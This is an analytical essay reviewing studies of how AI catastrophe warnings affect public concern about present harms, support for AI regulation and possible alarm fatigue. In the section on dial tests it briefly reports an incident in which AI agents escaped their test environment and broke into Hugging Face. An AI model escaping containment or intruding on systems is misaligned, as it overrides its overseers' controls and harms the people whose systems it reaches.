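The catastrophe headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of existential harm. The difference in ratings was a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6 per cent of the range. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the difference was only about 3 per cent of the range and could easily have been due to chance.

Present harms remained the larger worry. In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential harm, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read about catastrophe. In Study 1, the catastrophe headlines increased AI's perceived capability to cause present harms, perhaps because alarming stories make people warier of AI in general. The evidence for this increase was weaker in Study 3. Hou and colleagues' catastrophe packet also barely changed readers' views on whether AI will replace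 workers.

The main sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but it is nearly as strong evidence as 0.049 would be. Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the effect, because it tested for the same fall in a larger sample and found a slight rise. The published figures imply that the true change in Study 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested is unlikely.

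Study 3 didn't repeat Study 2 exactly, however. In Study 2, each person rated one of the statements about present harms, while in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were, so an effect confined to Britain would not have shown up in Study 3.

The impact ratings are also odd, because people judged that existential harms, if they happened, would have about as much impact as present ones such as biased decisions or misinformation. Taken literally, this means that losing control of civilisation would be about as bad as an increase in fake news. Some participants may have picked a high number for anything that sounded serious. Ratings that don't distinguish between these outcomes can't reliably show small changes in how much people care about one of them.

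In an earlier framing experiment, part of a nationally representative US survey, Brewer and Wilson compared a text presenting AI as social progress with one presenting it as Pandora's box. People who read the progress text showed more support for AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures, including menacing film robots, made no difference by themselves, though they altered the effect of the texts. The questions were about AI as a whole, so the results cannot show whether a gloomier view of its future displaced worries about its present uses. They do suggest that a frightening picture alone does little to shift opinion.

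### What one set of headlines leaves out

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. But the participants couldn't choose what to read, as people ordinarily do, and reading one article leaves less time for others. Someone who clicks on stories about extinction every morning and never reaches the report on lending software may end up knowing little about it, even if no single headline lowered her concern.

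Ratings also let people avoid choosing between the two dangers. Someone can rate both 9 out of 10, but she has only one vote and will perhaps write only one letter to her member of parliament. Psychologists use "finite pool of worry" to describe the idea that concern about one problem leaves less for others. The experiments suggest that five headlines about AI catastrophe don't crowd out concern about present harms, but a year of them might.

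Freire and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review. They think the experiments are evidence against the simple hypothesis that warnings of catastrophe make individuals less concerned about present harms, but that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. They contrast the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

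### Longer warnings and new audiences

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard a much fuller warning than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

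The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but this overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The average, taking the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

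The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

No self-described expert moved up, but there were only ten of them, and the 20 per cent who moved down were two people. The pattern among the others is clearer. It isn't because the better-informed started with higher estimates and had less room to move, since estimates before the talk didn't differ reliably between the groups. People who had already heard the arguments probably had less to learn from hearing them again. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, after about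 an hour. (Whether their new estimates were better ones is a separate matter.)

The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent agreed before it began that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would, and who also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selected audience and the possible social pressure.

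None of the survey questions was about present harms, so the study can't show whether anyone became less concerned about them. Its main use here is to suggest looking separately at newcomers. If catastrophe warnings distract anyone, it is most likely to be newcomers, because their views change most, and an average across thousands of people could hide an effect on them.

The number of people new to the idea that AI could cause human extinction may be shrinking. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risk, has run a series of surveys asking Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Its post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who listed AI, robots or computers rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in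 the latest survey in 2026. With about 300 people in each survey, the last rise is larger than sampling chance would usually produce. But the participants came from an online panel, and the Observatory calls the method rough and says not everyone takes the questions seriously.

An earlier study by the Observatory asked 500 American and Dutch people the same question before and after they read an article or watched a video about the danger. Across the ten items tested, an average of 40 per cent of people added AI to their list or moved it up. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. This study had no control group either, and people who have just watched a video about AI can guess what the second questionnaire is meant to measure.

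Because the list has three places, AI could move up only if something else moved down or dropped off. But it displaced another possible cause of extinction, such as a pandemic or an asteroid. A person who replaces asteroids with AI on this list may be just as angry about biased lending software as before.

### What the newspapers cover

Extinction has not taken over news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative effect of AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement. About half (50.6 per cent) covered risks classed as societal, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights-related risks,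 such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2 per cent mentioned existential risks. An article could count in more than one category.

These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the articles, and across all the categories its labels agreed only moderately with those of human coders. Existential risk, however, was one of the six categories it identified well enough for the researchers to report. They also couldn't collect most paywalled articles. The "societal" category includes jobs that AI may take in future, so it isn't limited to present harms.

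Environmental harm, such as AI's use of electricity and water, appeared in 1.9 per cent of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. A critic could reasonably call that neglect. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones did (9.1 per cent against 6.8) and environmental harm less (0.7 against 2.4). This is what we would expect if existential risk drew attention away from environmental harm, but right-leaning outlets may also be less interested in environmental stories in general.

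The same team's study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that right-leaning American outlets tended to stress extinction and loss of control when they wrote about AI safety, while left-leaning ones wrote more about weak guardrails. Yet 36 per cent of the right-leaning outlets' articles covered discrimination or toxic content, compared with 25 per cent in left-leaning outlets, although some of the complaints were about bias against conservatives. The right-leaning outlets therefore covered other harms despite their interest in extinction, and politics seems to explain more of their choices than any shortage of space.

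Neither study shows how the mix of coverage changed over time, so neither can show whether warnings of catastrophe displaced coverage of present harms. If nobody had mentioned extinction, discrimination might have made up 40 per cent of coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT by sorting sentences about AI by the kind of situation they describe. The share of sentences that gave a warning rose to as much as three times its earlier level. Mentions of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no further explanation also became more common.

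Sentences about someone in a bad situation, by contrast, fell to 61 per cent of their earlier share. The researchers could not explain the decline, and the sentences were too unspecific to show that general alarm had replaced concern for real victims. The growth of vague warnings may be the more important finding, because someone who reads only that AI is dangerous learns nothing about the risk of extinction or about how AI could affect her loan.

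### What lawmakers and funders do

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps to examine each one. In their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The critics then infer that these effects draw effort away from present harms.

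Swoboda and colleagues consider most arguments that warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they attribute both the funding and the increase in warnings to ChatGPT's success. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down dangers. Politicians have still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws about deepfakes but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which reported that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as warnings of catastrophe spread, and that organisations working on ethics continued to receive funding.

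The examples that Swoboda and colleagues give are useful evidence against the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda. They are weaker evidence against the claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, because a government that passed four laws on deepfakes might have passed six. Swoboda and colleagues ask critics to show that talk of extinction caused the effects they complain of, but the examples don't show what would have happened without such talk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the examples, which are all matters of public record.

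Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing on the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They accept that it emphasised existential risk, but say this is normal for an international meeting about global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming instead of habitat loss. That may be true, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and giving most of them to extinction leaves fewer for anything else. They do concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data might reduce present harms without reducing existential risk.

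How much concern about catastrophe competes with concern about present harms depends partly on what a law covers. A rule that made companies investigate and report serious failures could apply both to a laboratory that lost control of a powerful model and to Anna's bank. The California bill applied only to the largest models, and Newsom said he vetoed it partly because smaller, specialised systems could prove just as disruptive. The software that refused Anna's loan is probably one of these smaller systems, so the bill would not have helped her. It would have harmed her only if legislators had dropped a bill on lending to make time for it.

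## Which warnings build support for AI rules?

Most people already want governments to regulate AI, whether they're thinking of lending software or extinction. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which two in three Americans said the government had done too little, with almost no difference between the parties.

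With support this high, a warning can't raise it much further. Campaigners usually want something harder to get, such as a signature, a letter or support for a strict rule. Several recent studies have compared how different warnings affect these outcomes, and campaigners often conclude from them that they should stop leading with extinction.

### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and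 the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. People rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Nine per cent of those who read the fearful article answered 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, or roughly 27 people compared with 6 in groups of about 300.

Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was higher after each of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. According to an automatic summary on the forum where she posted her results, hope increased support for regulation, but the experiment can't show that hope was the reason.

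Readers who felt more afraid after reading tended to support regulation more, not less. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well partly because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits the research on efficacy. But she could randomise only the articles, not readers' feelings and beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have found an article about its promise more convincing.

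The result was clearer for a six-month pause on some AI development, where the fearful article had the strongest effect. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense, because readers who learn that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to want them to stop. A hopeful article might therefore hinder a campaign for a pause, even though it might help a campaign for a regulator.

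Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk or talk to someone about it. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results. Johanna also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to be cautious. Her funding came from Lightspeed Grants.

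### Eighteen messages in competition

All of Johanna's articles were about catastrophe, so her experiment couldn't show whether another theme would have worked better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans that October to find out which of six themes would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three short messages about each theme: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

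Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well and were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average score.

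Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than their abstract, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about them one at a time, but it measures only how the messages compare with each other. A message's score rises when someone picks it as the strongest and falls when someone picks it as the weakest. Each question produces one pick of each kind, so the gains and losses across all 18 messages cancel out, and some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive.

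A message about jobs could win every comparison with one about extinction even if it led only a few more people to act. For example, all 100 people in a group might find the jobs message slightly stronger, though 60 would sign a petition after reading it and 55 would after reading about extinction. The survey had no control group and didn't ask anyone to sign anything, so it can't show whether the extinction messages had a small effect, a large one or none.

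The survey is also weak evidence about whether the winning theme leads people to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could also change the theme's average a lot. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. A different set of extinction messages might likewise have done better or worse.

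### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- Avoidance of death: reminders of their own mortality make people anxious, so they defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to their existing beliefs. Psychologists call this account terror management theory.
- Poor intuition for exponential growth: people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unrealistic.
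- Lack of personal reference: people engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three barriers come from research on other subjects. The survey did not test them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. The ranking would look the same if people found extinction implausible, or if they believed in the danger but thought a petition wouldn't help.

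Some of their evidence also fits poorly with the first barrier. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, although they presumably brought death to mind too. Google searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. The death evidently didn't make people avoid the story. A stranger's death may be less threatening than one's own, but Trippenbach and colleagues explain the interest by saying that any parent can imagine losing a child, which supports the third barrier better than the first.

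They treat *The Day After* as an exception, a film about an existential threat that succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War. But the studies Fiske reviewed found that the film didn't change people's views on arms control, so it may not have been a success.

Poor intuition for exponential growth should be the easiest of the three to test. Researchers could give some people a short lesson on doubling before they read about extinction, and see whether the message affects them more than it affects people who had no lesson.

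### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published the most direct evidence on which warnings lead people to act in March 2026. Its pre-registered trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

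In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab said it would measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It hoped to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. However, it also studies climate campaigns, and a reader might want to see the exact wording of the environmental message that came first.

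The index scores each harm relative to the most mobilising one, which is set at 100. A score of 14 therefore doesn't necessarily mean near-total failure, and the environment's score of 100 doesn't mean that everyone who read about it was willing to act. We can infer little about the size of an effect from the 14 alone. For example, suppose that the index used only petition signatures and that zero stood for people who had read about no harm. Both rows of this invented table would then give extinction the same score.

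| Signed after reading nothing | Signed after the environmental text | Signed after the extinction text | Score for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 26% | 14 |
| 10% | 45% | 15% | 14 |

In the first row, the extinction text gained one signature per hundred readers, and none of the texts had much effect. In the second row, it gained five, which might be useful to a campaign, although the environmental text gained 35. If zero meant something else, such as the lowest possible answer on a questionnaire, the score wouldn't show whether the extinction text worked better than giving readers no text.

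The gap between the first- and last-ranked harms is more trustworthy than the order of the harms in between, because small differences could be due to chance. Social Change Lab planned for eight groups in its proposal. If the trial kept to that number and the groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people, and a difference of six percentage points between two groups could just about arise by chance.

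The petition total is impressive because most message tests measure only what people say they intend to do. But the total can't show which text persuaded people, since some would have signed without reading any text. Signing a petition at the end of a survey also takes much less effort than writing a letter or joining a march.

Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, under two quite different methods. This is good evidence that it is a comparatively weak way to prompt people to act. The results are less consistent about what to use instead. Jobs came first in the American survey but scored only 58 in Britain, where the top harm was one the American survey had left out. The news can also affect the order. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about children's safety in people's comments during the week when the scandal over nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

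Worry is also a poor predictor of action. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60 per cent were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. But relationships scored well below jobs in the British trial.

### From data centres to catastrophe

A campaign can also begin with a familiar problem and bring in catastrophe later. Engagious, an American opinion research firm, tried this in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

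Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in this order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the incident in July when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI threatening humanity by itself.
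4. Specific rules, among them government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

Engagious reports that this script worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. In the first round, Engagious had supported the warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified and no longer saw the warnings about future dangers as scaremongering.

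The result can help people choose between citing a famous name and citing a documented event, and it suggests that the evidence behind a warning can matter as much as its subject. But the incident may not fully explain the result, because Engagious also changed other parts of the message between the rounds. It replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The published summary does not include the number of participants, dial scores or a sponsor.

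Engagious also did not report trying the steps in a different order. A script that began with the Hugging Face incident, or with extinction, might have worked just as well. At most, the test shows that people accepted talk of catastrophe when it came after more familiar problems and a real example.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more receptive to particular measures. If these results hold in larger samples, campaigners may not need to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support safety tests.

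### How the question changes the answer

Support for a rule also depends on the alternative a pollster offers. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from online panels, asking them to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
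| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved the more powerful systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent of voters chose the ban, but only 21 per cent chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the survey to back their case. Most people seem to want safeguards, and will choose a ban if they aren't offered anything milder.

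A similar pair of questions about local data centres kept the wording of the ban the same. Fifty-seven per cent wanted to ban a data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safeguards. The safeguards included both job protections and safety requirements, so the results don't show which of them lowered support for the ban.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 per cent for national security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute presents this as evidence that support holds when the wording changes, and a majority backed oversight in all eight. But the questions also described different policies, so the 19-point range reflects both the wording and how much people want each policy.

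Some of the highest figures came from agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to produce agreement. When the institute polled voters, 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The statement combines a claim about danger with a demand for action and mentions no drawbacks, so people who have hardly thought about the subject can easily say yes. Asking people to choose between two policies, each with its drawbacks, is a better guide to what they would support in a real debate.

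### Should extinction come last?

The studies measured different things, which limits how far one can combine them.

| Study | Sample | What it compared | Outcome | Result for catastrophe | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles, and a control group | Perceived risk, support for rules | All three articles raised support for regulation; fear did most for a pause | Oxford student with a grant from Lightspeed Grants |
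| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Most and least compelling message | Existential risk had the lowest average | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Texts on different harms | Willingness to act | Extinction scored 14, the lowest | Social Change Lab, to help campaigners |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal groups, size unpublished | Two versions of a script | Reactions while listening | More plausible after a real incident | Engagious; sponsor unpublished |
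| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely American voters | Different policy choices | Support for rules | 84% wanted Congress to address loss of control | AI Policy Institute |

Only Johanna's experiment used a control group to test how warnings of catastrophe affect support for particular rules, and the warnings raised support. The two rankings don't contradict this. They suggest that a campaigner with thirty seconds, one leaflet and a general audience should probably choose a subject other than extinction, but not that mentioning extinction makes people less willing to support regulation.

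The choice of warning also depends on which rule the campaigner wants. Suppose Anna, the baker, reads that a new data centre will strain her town's water supply, and signs a petition for AI regulation. Her member of parliament could satisfy her with a limit on water use. That might be a good law, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A campaign that counted only signatures would record the environmental message as a success for both water limits and protections against dangerous models.

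Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to broader rules. Public anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into environmental policy. They also admit that the pressure could produce nothing beyond parental controls for chatbots. Their survey did not test whether people moved by a message about jobs or children would go on to support rules for the most powerful models.

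In a September 2026 Opinium poll for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 69 per cent of British adults wanted more AI regulation. Thirty-seven per cent wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether. A warning could increase support for regulation without changing how many people want a pause. In Johanna's experiment, fear did the most to increase support for a pause.

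People may also want governments to deal with a danger that doesn't move them to act themselves. Someone can expect the government to prevent a nuclear accident, for example, without ever having signed a petition about reactors. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports a survey that asked people to pick three priorities for their government on AI. They most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, and at least a quarter chose preventing human extinction. This doesn't conflict with extinction's low score in Britain.

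Seismic Foundation and its partners want to reduce catastrophic risk, so their finding that warning of extinction is a poor way to persuade people is inconvenient for many of their allies, which makes it more believable. But their survey also supports a strategy they recommend. Engagious describes the arguments in the pro-AI script it tested as "weak" and doesn't say who wrote them, so its comparison with the opposing side may not have been fair.

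Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and suggest that its members are unusual. Even if they are, a campaign looking for more people like them might still do well to talk about extinction. None of these studies tested how to persuade members of parliament in private meetings, which is a different task.

The size of a protest doesn't settle which warnings build support, either. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026. The march had about 300 people at its peak, which was tiny for London, but a protest the summer before by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, had drawn only a few dozen. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The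 marchers were concerned about labour, art, democracy and human dignity as well as safety, so the turnout can't show how many people a warning about extinction alone would have brought out.

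## Does repeated alarm make people stop listening?

Campaigns repeat warnings that persuade people. The Bulletin announces a clock reading every January, and IMD has announced five since September 2024. Suppose Anna sleeps badly after hearing the first report on the radio, and then switches to a music station when the fourth comes on. Critics would call her desensitised, but she might be bored, have stopped believing the people who run the clock, be preoccupied with food prices, or have decided that nobody can do anything about AI.

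### Four ways to stop responding

People use "desensitisation" or "numbing" for all of these reactions, but each would leave different traces in the data.

| Process | What has happened to Anna | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The announcement is so familiar that she barely notices it | Attention shrinks with each repetition, even if the warnings are accurate, and recovers when the signal changes or stops for a while |
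| Cry-wolf effect | She expected a disaster that hasn't come, so she trusts the warner less | Trust falls after failed warnings and recovers after accurate ones |
| Competition among worries | Flour prices have pushed AI out of her mind | Concern about AI falls as another concern rises, and returns when that one passes |
| Fatalism | She believes the warning but sees no point in acting on it | Belief stays high while efficacy and action fall |

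A poll that shows concern falling cannot show whether the cause is habituation, lost trust or competing worries. It would miss fatalism altogether, because fatalists still tell pollsters that they are very concerned. These problems also need different remedies. A redesigned clock might regain the attention of people who are bored, but a louder alarm would give people who have stopped trusting the warner another reason for doubt.

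Habituation is easy to produce in a laboratory. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. It dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. This is evidence that repetition reduces attention, but it doesn't show that repetition reduces concern, since someone who stops looking at a pop-up may still believe that viruses are dangerous.

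The idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which a new worry reduces concern about others, has found less support in tests. Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave people a large new worry at a known date. They reported in 2023 that attention to climate change fell, but that people who worried more about Covid-19 also tended to worry more about the climate. If AI is similar, another crisis could draw attention away from it without making people less concerned about it.

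### The terror alert that never went green

The closest official precedent for a doomsday clock is the colour-coded alert scale that the American government introduced in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Like the clocks, it turned expert judgement about several dangers into a single reading. The national level never fell below yellow. The level for air travel went to orange in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, and stayed there until the scale ended in 2011, so passengers heard about the orange alert at airports for more than four years.

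In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, asked a task force to review the colour-coded terrorism alert scale. The task force reported that the public was indifferent to the scale at best and lacked confidence in it at worst. Officials also complained that people learned very little from a colour about the threat or what to do. In April 2011 the department replaced the scale with written alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and expire on a stated date.

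The new system had the opposite problem. Officials set the threshold for an alert so high that they issued none in more than four years. Alerts covered only specific threats, so officials couldn't use them when they had good reason to worry but no details. In December 2015 they added a less urgent "bulletin" for general threats.

The task force's findings fit habituation, since the reading hardly changed, and the cry-wolf effect, since no attack on the scale of 2001 followed. They also fit the simpler explanation that the colours were uninformative from the start. The task force didn't try to separate the three. Its review is good evidence that people can stop paying attention to a permanently high reading, but it doesn't show that Americans stopped fearing terrorism.

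### When the tornado doesn't come

Weather warnings provide better evidence, because forecasters issue thousands of them and soon learn which were wrong. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the country with different false-alarm rates to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. They studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and accounted for other influences on casualties, such as a storm's strength.

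Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They inferred that people in places with many false alarms were slower to take shelter, but they did not observe how anyone responded to the warnings.

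In a 2015 laboratory study, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. The researchers found some evidence that people followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but slightly reducing the false alarms made no reliable difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

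Later surveys on tornado warnings had conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms, although their impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match the record. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in which neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took shelter. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed there were many false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act.

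The cry-wolf effect for weather warnings is probably real in some conditions, but it is far from automatic. If a tornado warning means spending ten minutes in a basement, people may accept three false alarms to be safe when the fourth is real. It is less clear what people should do in response to an AI warning, and they can't find out within the hour whether it was right.

### Deadlines that pass

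Climate campaigners have counted down to real dates, which a doomsday clock doesn't do. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, launched a campaign saying the world had 100 months to prevent runaway warming. The months ran out at the end of 2016. In 2018 the UN's climate panel published scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, in which net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Newspapers reported this as "12 years" to save the planet.

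Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in 2019 that such deadlines are dangerous. If the date passes and daily life goes on, some people may conclude that the scientists were wrong, while others who believed the deadline may conclude that it is too late. The argument is plausible, but their paper was a commentary and didn't test how audiences react.

American opinion doesn't suggest that decades of climate warnings wore people out. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities sort Americans into six groups by their views on global warming. The most worried group, the "alarmed", grew from under a fifth of the public in 2017 to about a third in 2021, then shrank to about a quarter by 2024. Concern can therefore rise even after many years of warnings, and later fall. But few Americans will have heard of the British deadline, so these figures can't show what happens when a deadline passes.

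### What ten quiet years should teach

People can reasonably believe a warning somewhat less after a quiet period. Suppose a listener thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe.

The chance of ten quiet years is about 35 per cent at the higher risk (0.9 to the power of 10) and about 90 per cent at the lower one (0.99 to the power of 10). She began with even odds, so her probability for the higher risk is now 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or about 28 per cent.

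| Quiet years | Belief that the yearly risk is 10% | Her average estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |

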